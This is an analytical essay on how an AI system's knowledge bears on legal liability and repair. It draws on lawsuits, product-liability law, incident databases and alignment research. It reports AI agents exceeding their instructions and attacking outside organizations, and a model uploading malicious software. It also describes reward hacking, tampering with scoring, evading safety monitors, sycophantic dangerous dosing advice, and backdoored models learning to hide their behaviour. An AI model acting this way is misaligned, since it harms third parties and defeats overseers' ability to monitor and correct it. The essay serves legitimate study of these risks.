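| Feature of the system | What it is evidence of | Example |
|---|---|---|
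| Its goals | Human intent | A reward for getting around copyright protections |
| Its predictions | Whether people could have foreseen the harm | A logged warning that a plan is risky |
| Its safeguards | Whether people took reasonable care | Filters that users can easily defeat |

The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, and give more weight to the links where human choices contributed most.

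When people built the feature in question, its design is good evidence of what they were trying to do. RealPage sold software that recommended rents to competing landlords. According to the US government's complaint, RealPage used the landlords' confidential data and required them to justify any departure from its recommendations. If so, someone at RealPage decided where the data came from and how hard it should be for landlords to reject a recommendation.

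Predictions are harder, because a model and its maker don't have the same information. Mukherjee and Chang identify two kinds of machine foresight, one of which is the knowledge a model absorbs from its training text. They argue that a developer who trains a system on text describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of that risk, though they leave the limits of this principle to the courts.

That seems too strong. A large language model's training text describes nearly every danger known to humanity, so its developer could hardly call any harm unforeseeable. It also concerns the wrong fact. B's training text may well have included the fact that 10 millilitres can injure a child, but the developer needed to foresee that B would recommend that dose anyway, and no pharmacology textbook contains that information.

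The other kind is a risk assessment that the system produces as it runs, such as a confidence score or a logged warning. Mukherjee and Chang have better precedents for this kind. Courts have long used companies' internal studies, including Ford's analysis of the costs and benefits of a safer Pinto, as evidence of what the companies knew. But someone at Ford wrote that analysis for colleagues to read, whereas a model may write a warning that nobody sees until after the harm.

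How much a system's prediction of harm matters here depends on whether there was time to act on it. If B writes "10 is dangerous" and sends its answer a second later, no employee could stop it. But Claude Mythos 5 noted the danger of publishing its package long before it did so, and a monitor that responded to this warning could have halted the run. To decide whether Anthropic should have had such a monitor, a court would have to examine the company's safeguards, and the prediction would be one piece of evidence about them.

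Predictions can also be unstable. Mukherjee and Chang suggest using them in Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Mythos 5 once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when challenged. If stopping to check would have cost $10,000 and an attack on a real target would cause $300,000 of damage, the expected loss is $15,000 at 5% and $6,000 at 2%, so the developer would be negligent under the first estimate but not the second.

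Sometimes the system never had the relevant information. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Its sensors had tracked her, but its software classified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over. A court would have no prediction of harm to use as evidence against Cruise, so it would have to ask why the design allowed the car to move after a collision the software had misclassified.

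Mukherjee and Chang say that their proposal is not strict liability, since a developer would not be at fault for an unforeseeable harm. But by their definition, a harm is unforeseeable only if neither the developer's reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions revealed it. A developer that had made every reasonable inquiry could therefore be at fault because the system had logged a single prediction of the harm. Elsewhere they describe such logs more cautiously, as evidence of what a reasonable person with the same tool would have foreseen. Courts would do better to adopt the cautious version, which allows a developer to show that the warning appeared among thousands of false alarms or came too late.

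### When no programmer chose the behavior

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the dispute over cryptocurrency trades at around 250 times the market rate, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge instead of the program's.

Maxime Boonen, a director of the trading firm B2C2, designed its software to set prices using the orders already on the exchange. He gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to use if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In April 2017, the exchange changed some passwords and forgot to update its own pricing program, which left too few orders. Because of the shortage, the exchange's system flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback.

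Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if one side should have known of the mistake, but only if that side behaved unconscionably. Neither firm's staff knew about the trades until afterward, so the judges asked whether Boonen had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to profit from that.

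The judges found that he was mainly protecting B2C2 against unexpected events and had thought such a trade unlikely. The morning after, he sent the exchange an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The exchange argued that this showed he knew there must have been a mistake. The judges answered that the email showed only what he thought after seeing the trades, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a mistake would hardly have reacted that way.

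Two parts of this reasoning also apply to systems that learn. The judges did not expect programmers to be "prophets", so it would have been enough for Boonen to foresee the type of mistake. Likewise, B's developer need not have foreseen this father's question if it knew that B tended to agree with users. The judges also considered what people learned later, up to the moment of the trade, so it matters if someone discovers that a program is exploiting a mistake and lets it continue. This rule suits AI agents because their operators often learn what the agents do only by watching them.

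The rest of the reasoning in *Quoine* depends on Boonen's software being repeatable and doing exactly what he had programmed it to do. A language model is also repeatable if it always picks the most probable next word, but nobody specified what it should say in each case. The important fact in *Quoine* was that someone had chosen the price and could explain why.

Suppose B2C2 had used an agent that learned to trade by trial and error. It sees ether on sale for a hundredth of the usual price, records that the seller must have misplaced a decimal point, and buys. If a human trader had done this, the contract would be void. But the agent's developers knew nothing about the sale and never taught it to look for mistakes, so if a court considered only what they knew, the contract would stand. B2C2 could then keep the profit from every error its agent recognized.

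A court could avoid this by treating the agent's information as the firm's when deciding whether to cancel the sale. The objection that a model's information is not its maker's is weaker here, because cancellation doesn't require anyone to be at fault and only returns a gain that the firm had no good claim to. But before fining the firm for dishonesty, a court should still look for a person who knew.

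### Rules that do not require knowledge

An injured person can sometimes avoid having to prove what a manufacturer knew by suing over a defective product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer knew or should have known about the defect. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules from 1985 cover earlier products.

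Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A chatbot that doubles a child's dose seems to fail that test whether it is mistaken like A or flattering like B. The directive does not treat bare information as a product, and the developer might raise this as a defense. A court would then have to decide whether the fault lay in the information or in the software. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

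One of the defenses does depend on knowledge. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, unless the member state has removed this defense. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a developer's own ignorance is no excuse. The defense would not help B's developer much, because researchers had been publishing evidence of sycophancy for years.

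American law is less settled. Mukherjee and Chang report that courts have often refused to treat software as a product, reasoning that it only provides information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal court in Florida let a product claim against a chatbot company proceed because the claim concerned the chatbot's design. Even when such claims proceed, the usual American test for a design defect is whether a reasonable alternative could have reduced the *foreseeable* risks, so constructive knowledge still matters.

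California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower than either. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence that they could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. B's developer could not argue in court that the model is to blame because it knew the dose and chose to lie, but could still argue that no careful developer would have expected the lie. This rule may be useful for juries, given the evidence that people who blame an AI system more tend to blame the humans behind it less.

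A proposed federal law, still only a discussion draft, could go further. According to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which appears to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Victims would not have to prove that the developer meant the attack to happen. Lawmakers could still require them to prove that it was foreseeable, so the rule would not by itself be strict liability.

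### What the current lawsuits allege

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped.

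Ignoring a sign and missing one involve different states of mind. A company that ignores a sign has seen it and may be reckless, while one that misses it is at most negligent, unless it arranged not to see it. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That makes it more plausible that OpenAI missed the attack itself than that it ignored it, but doesn't settle what its staff had noticed in the preceding weeks.

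The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents could count as warnings, like the 30 incidents with Knoller's dogs, but only if OpenAI knew about them before July. Incidents it discovered later would show only that the problem was widespread.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. The company says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

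Four nonprofit groups filed a broader suit in California four days earlier. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of knowing that they have no reliable way to control their systems. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly."

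Such statements are good evidence that the companies knew AI could be dangerous in general, but much weaker evidence of what they knew about any particular harm. Knoller had received warnings about her own two dogs, while a forecast that AI might end in catastrophe does not show that the speaker expected a particular test to go wrong. California's allegation about the weeks before the attack is closer to what a court would need to judge recklessness. General warnings better support the order about future conduct that the nonprofits want.

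Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. It also says OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and that the product encourages harm, including self-harm and violence.

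PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims. These claims ordinarily require different evidence. If OpenAI's employees wrote the warnings that Florida describes, their knowledge could count as the company's and support the fraud claim. For negligence, Florida could instead show that a careful company would have recognized the risks. For strict liability, it could focus on the product without relying on the warnings, although they might help show that a safer design was available.

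None of these suits depends on showing that a model understood it was doing harm. Transcripts in which agents acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions could still help California if OpenAI had similar transcripts from before the attack and failed to read them.

### The reward for not looking

If evidence of knowledge increases a developer's liability, the developer may be better off without the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new medical assistant has B's habit, and that the habit would cause $50 million in injuries. A test that would certainly reveal it costs $1 million, and retraining to remove it costs another $2 million. A developer that tests, and retrains if necessary, expects to spend $1 million + (10% × $2 million), or $1.2 million.

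If developers had to pay only for dangers they knew about, this developer would save $1.2 million by not testing. If they also had to pay for dangers a reasonable test would have revealed, not testing would leave it with a 10% chance of owing $50 million, an average cost of $5 million. The test would then be worthwhile, as it would be under strict liability.

That calculation assumes that victims can prove their case. Without the developer's test results, they may be unable to show that their injuries came from a habit of the assistant's rather than from isolated errors. If they recovered only a fifth of their losses, the expected cost of not testing would fall to $1 million, and not testing would again cost less than testing. The EU directive partly addresses this problem. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must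 presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But a developer that never tested has no results to disclose. In such cases, the directive also lets courts presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Extra penalties for knowing about a danger apply to a developer that finds the habit in testing and releases the assistant anyway, not to one that removes the habit first. So the threat of these penalties should discourage testing before release only if the developer doubts that it could fix what it found, or might want to sell the product regardless.

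The incentive is worse after an injury, because investigating what B represented can't undo the harm to the girl. A developer that stops at the log can call the answer a mistake, but one that reruns B with a neutral parent and gets 5 has created evidence that the assistant tells people what they want to hear. Anthropic faced this choice after its models' break-ins. Its July account, in which Claude believed it was in a simulation, was the more comfortable one for the company, and a developer interested only in avoiding liability would have kept it. Anthropic withdrew that account after further work, so fear of liability does not always prevail, but the public should not have to depend on developers to investigate against their own interests.

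In American federal courts, a victim generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise delay the repairs. Many courts do not extend this protection to the findings of an investigation. Extending it would encourage AI developers to investigate, but could also deprive victims of their best evidence.

Lawmakers can instead require companies to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which would leave out an attack that only damaged computers. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls also counts, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke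 it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The deception category shows how a duty to report can discourage investigation. A developer whose monitor missed something has to investigate why before it can discover that the model was deceiving it, so a developer that doesn't investigate may have nothing to report.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, including by trying to provoke bad behavior, and to document and report serious incidents. Under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone, the provider must also investigate after a serious incident. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause before it has informed the authorities.

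Investigators can also demand records, but this may be slow. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, more than two months after the Hugging Face attack (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In its lawsuit, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

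A better trigger for the duty would be an event that people can observe without knowing what the model represented, such as an agent entering a system outside its instructions. The developer would then have to keep the full transcript and the exact version of the model, so that an outside investigator could rerun the model even if the developer would rather not know the result.

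## What knowledge says about future harm and its repair

A developer can decide later whether assistant B deserves blame, but it needs to work out quickly whether B will mislead other parents and how to stop it. Finding out what B knew helps with both, because harm done knowingly usually has a different cause from harm done by mistake.

### Misalignment and mistakes

Google DeepMind uses this distinction in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways AI can cause harm into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm that its developer did not intend, but does not know it is doing so. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people and systems, when changing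 any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

In one of their examples of a mistake, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If the agent had known and overloaded the line anyway, that would be misalignment, though the blackout would be the same.

Each area covers harms that similar measures can prevent. Nothing works against the people trying to prevent a system's mistakes, so ordinary safety engineering, such as thorough testing, should work about as well as it does for human error. A misaligned system may find a way around the safeguards, so Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat it like an untrusted employee, with limited access and constant monitoring.

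They use "knowingly" very broadly. In their fuller definition, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe to detect it in the activations, even if the system cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings, as when a chatbot jokes about death and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral.

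This covers many cases that the working standard for knowledge would exclude. A program that gives lower scores to loan applicants from a minority group is misaligned even if nothing in it represents the result as harmful. A trading agent is also misaligned if its training has led it to "honestly believe" that its insider trading is legitimate.

The broad definition of misalignment helps in choosing a repair. For example, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. If its training produced that habit, Anthropic has to change the training whether or not the model sincerely believed the conclusion. But the definition is too broad for assigning blame, because an incident can count as misalignment without anyone having shown that the system knew, in the ordinary sense, what it was doing.

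The definition is also unclear in some cases. Shah and colleagues list sycophancy as an example of misalignment, so B is misaligned. A learned the wrong dose from its training text, and they count faulty training data as an intrinsic reason, so A might be misaligned too. Yet they call it a mistake when a system takes a sarcastic remark seriously and recommends glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and that seems much closer to what A did. It is simpler to ask whether the system represented the harm. A did not, so it made a mistake.

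### What one knowing harm predicts

Suppose that 5% of AI systems are disposed to accept harm in order to succeed. In any one test, these systems knowingly cause harm 20% of the time, and the rest do so 1% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a single incident can reveal about a system's disposition.

Imagine testing 10,000 systems once each. Of the 500 with the disposition, 100 do knowing harm. Of the other 9,500, 95 do. So the probability that a system has the disposition, given that it did knowing harm, is:

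100 / (100 + 95) ≈ 51%

One instance of knowing harm raises the probability from 5% to 51%, and raises the chance that the system will knowingly do harm in its next test from about 2% to about 11%.

A mistake that is equally common in both groups leaves the probability at 5%. If every system makes the mistake in 10% of tests, 50 of the 500 and 950 of the 9,500 will make it, and 50 is 5% of those 1,000. The mistake does predict that A will go on giving the wrong dose of this medicine, but not that A will accept harm elsewhere.

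Some mistakes are stronger evidence of the disposition than others. A system that cares little about harm may not check its facts, so it may make more mistakes that a quick check would prevent. If systems with the disposition made such a mistake in 10% of tests and other systems in 5%, one mistake would raise the probability that a system has the disposition from 5% to about 10%.

Investigators are also rarely certain that a system knew it was doing harm, because lie detectors are unreliable. If an investigator thinks knowing harm and an uninformative mistake are equally likely, the probability of the disposition is about 28%, halfway between 51% for knowing harm and 5% for an uninformative mistake.

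The number of tests matters even more. In 100 tests, a system with the disposition would do knowing harm about 20 times, and one without it about once. Knowing harm in only one of 100 tests is therefore strong evidence against the disposition. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity tests are run many thousands of times, so searching the records could turn up a rare lapse by almost any model. Recreating the situation to see how often the harm recurs is more informative. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which did severe harm in most runs.

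### Whether there is a disposition to find

The calculation assumes that a system that accepts harm in one situation is more likely to accept it in others. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could produce such a tendency. They trained a large Claude model, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's own training tasks that they knew a model could cheat on.

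Hacker-Opus went on to attack outside organizations in simulated security tests. In one test, its instructions said it had access to the real internet and that everything outside the exercise was out of scope. It attacked an outside system even after describing it as real. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons, then carried out its own attack. The version of the model from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

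Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, so anyone who saw one of these acts would have been right to expect others. But it behaved well in tests with no obvious grader, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. If a model knowingly does harm for a score, that may be weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is scoring it.

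Other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can make it misbehave much more widely, which they call emergent misalignment. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this effect consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, and stopping the training early usually prevented it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor features of the training text. So a developer can't assume that a model that knowingly did one kind of harm will do every other kind.

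In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat without permission also scored worse on measures of wider misconduct, such as blackmail and framing a colleague. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. This suggests that whether a system represents its act as forbidden helps predict its wider misconduct.

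A model's statements about permission are a much worse guide. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents meant to convince it that cheating was acceptable. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had neither the documents nor the permission. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct.

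### Choosing the repair

If a system caused harm because it lacked information, the obvious way to fix it is to provide the information. A's developer could correct the training text or have A look up every dose. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping AI out of situations where a few errors could be catastrophic, introducing it in stages, and using "shields", which check that each action is safe before it takes effect. Pharmacy software that rejected any child's dose above 5 millilitres would be a shield against A. It would probably stop B too, although an agent intent on completing the father's order might send two orders of 5 millilitres.

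A system that wrongly thinks it has permission needs clearer limits. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company on the assumption that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope. It also wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies whatever the model discovers. A model that is told it has no access and then finds that it does has to work out what that means, and Mythos 5 decided that the internet must be fake.

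Clearer limits would have done little to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because many of them had already acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions. When a system knows the limits but puts success ahead of them, the developer has to change what training rewards. B's developer, for example, would have to stop rewarding agreement with users who are wrong.

Anthropic has found that flawed training tasks, especially those a model can complete only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misconduct. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of them for various problems, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them. Some flawed tasks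 still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

A model that did harm by mistake needs a different repair from one that knew about the harm and was indifferent to it. Swapping the two repairs would fix neither model and could waste months. But some measures make sense before anyone knows what the model knew. Closing an accidental internet connection protects outsiders from both kinds of model, so a developer should do that first, then investigate what the model knew before deciding how to retrain it.

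### Removing the conduct or only its signs

Retraining a model can make it behave well in tests without changing the tendency behind the harm. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right whether or not the coin was there.

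Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* compares ways of training a model to resist temptations such as blackmail. Training on examples of good behavior in situations very similar to the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the same kind of examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement. That result is more reassuring because the model had to apply what it learned to a different kind of situation.

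A model can do well on one test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail after training on situations like those in the blackmail test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail tests, but it acknowledges in its September assessment of the hacking incidents that audits before release gave no warning of misconduct that severe.

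In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that misconduct can also remain in the situations where a model learned it. They trained models on insecure computer code, which made them misbehave in unrelated conversations, then trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless replies. The models could then behave well on standard tests but misbehave when a question resembled the original coding tasks. Telling models during training that the bad behavior was acceptable, as Jose and Stastny did, had a similar weakness. Misconduct beyond the trained behavior disappeared from ordinary tests but came back when prompts resembled that instruction, even if the prompts meant the opposite. These repairs still often made misconduct rarer, even in the situations that triggered it.

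In the example with invented numbers, ten tests without a knowing harm would bring the probability of the disposition back down from 51% to about 11%, but only if a system with the disposition would still reveal it in 20% of tests. If retraining had taught the system to behave well whenever a situation looked like a test, clean results would be equally likely with or without the disposition, and the probability would stay at 51%.

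The main worry is that penalizing visible signs of misconduct will teach a model to hide it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a study in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden harmful behavior, then tried to remove it with standard safety training. Training on examples meant to provoke the behavior made the models better at concealing it. The study shows that such training can fail badly, but a behavior that researchers plant deliberately may be harder to remove than one that arises by accident.

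The same training method can make a model more honest or better at evading detection. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) recommends using a lie detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of the relevant kind of lies, and only with other precautions, such as keeping a separate monitor out of the training. Few detectors tested so far catch that many of the lies a model has learned to tell. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning because doing so might teach them to disguise it, but it discovered this year that it had accidentally done so in some training runs.

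A developer should therefore test a repair in situations that differ from those used in training, including some that resemble the original incident. It should also keep some monitors out of training, so that training gives the model no incentive to hide from them.

### Reasons to care less about what it knew

A system that doesn't know its answers are harmful can do as much damage as one that does. Suppose 1,000 parents a month ask about each of 20 medicines, and 5% of them favor a dangerous dose. System A is wrong about one medicine and recommends a dangerous dose to everyone who asks about it, so it gives 1,000 bad answers a month. System B knows the right dose for all 20 but agrees with every parent who favors a dangerous one, so it gives 50 bad answers per medicine, also 1,000 in total. With fewer medicines, A would do more harm than B.

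The victims need the same things in either case. Both girls need treatment for the same liver injury, and both families need to be able to pay for it. A compensation scheme that paid only after someone established what the chatbot represented would delay help to both.

Shah and colleagues still think that *severe* harm, meaning significant harm to humanity, is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misalignment or misuse. They argue that safeguards strong enough to stop a deliberate attack should also stop an error. They make two exceptions. A system doing scientific research might invent something catastrophic without recognizing the danger, and military competition might lead governments to use AI where a single error could be disastrous. Their argument also depends on developers using ordinary safety engineering. Anthropic admits that the tests behind its July disclosure relied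 largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

Knowledge can even make a system easier to correct. Shah and colleagues propose *informed oversight*, in which supervisors learn everything a system knew when it produced an output and then decide whether they endorse that output. Supervisors could ask the system to describe the main side effects of a plan and look for signs of dishonesty if it left one out. This can't work for a side effect the system doesn't know about. A research system that had unknowingly designed a catastrophic material could answer every question honestly and still give no warning.

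Some evidence suggests that questioning works. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that models trained to have hidden behaviors often readily confessed when asked directly, unless they had also been trained not to. Questioning worked less well with Mythos 5, which tended to take back its admissions. So a system that represents the harm is easier to correct only if its supervisors can find out what it represents, and training it to hide this would remove that advantage.

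Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably pursues its users' goals is more useful to people with bad ones. Repairing a system's disposition therefore doesn't guarantee less harm overall.

These objections are good reasons to compensate victims and contain a dangerous system before we know what it knew. They are weaker reasons to skip the investigation, because A and B need different repairs even when they do equal harm.

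### Recording intent in incident databases

To learn from many incidents at once, regulators and researchers need a consistent way to record them. Some classifications cover only outcomes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes one such classification, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which sorts harms by type and by whether they have already happened. Others also record intent, though not always the system's.

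The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, another edition of the CSET scheme, records severity and "probable level of intent" separately. An incident counts as deliberate or expected if at least one person or organization responsible for the system expected roughly the behavior that occurred. Of 100 classified incidents, 72 were accidents, 4 were deliberate or expected, and 24 were unclear. Under this scheme, B's answer would be an accident if it surprised everyone responsible for B, regardless of what B represented.

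The MIT AI Risk Repository comes closer to recording what the system knew. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies them by cause as well as effect, including whether a human or an AI system caused the harm and whether it was intentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. This definition of intent covers both purpose and knowledge, which the Model Penal Code treats separately.

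The table shows how these schemes would probably classify the two dosing cases.

| Scheme | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0, severity | Moderate | Moderate |
| CSETv0, intent | Accident | Accident, unless someone responsible expected it |
| MIT repository, cause and intent | AI, unintentional | AI, intentional if B expected an injury |
| DeepMind's areas | Mistake | Misalignment |

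Figures on intentional AI incidents include harm that people intended. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* labelled 51% of reported incidents as intentional, but the largest risk category was malicious actors, mostly people committing fraud. The Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows the intentional share rising every year from 2021 to 2025, along with the share caused by humans. To find out whether AI systems are knowingly causing harm more often, a researcher would have to count only incidents that are both intentional and caused by an AI system.

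Even that count would be unreliable, because a language model assigns the tracker's labels from reports that people choose to submit. The Initiative says the labels agree with experts' judgments about as well as two experts agree with each other. But public reports rarely include a full transcript, let alone the model's activations, so experts who have only the report can't see what the system represented either.

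Severity is usually easier to establish than intent and less likely to change during an investigation. Database maintainers who relied on Anthropic's July account would have recorded Mythos 5's upload of malicious software as unintentional and would have had to reconsider that label in September, but the number of outside systems that installed the package did not change. An entry for intent should therefore include whose intent it describes, the evidence for it and the date of its last review, and should allow "unknown" as an answer.
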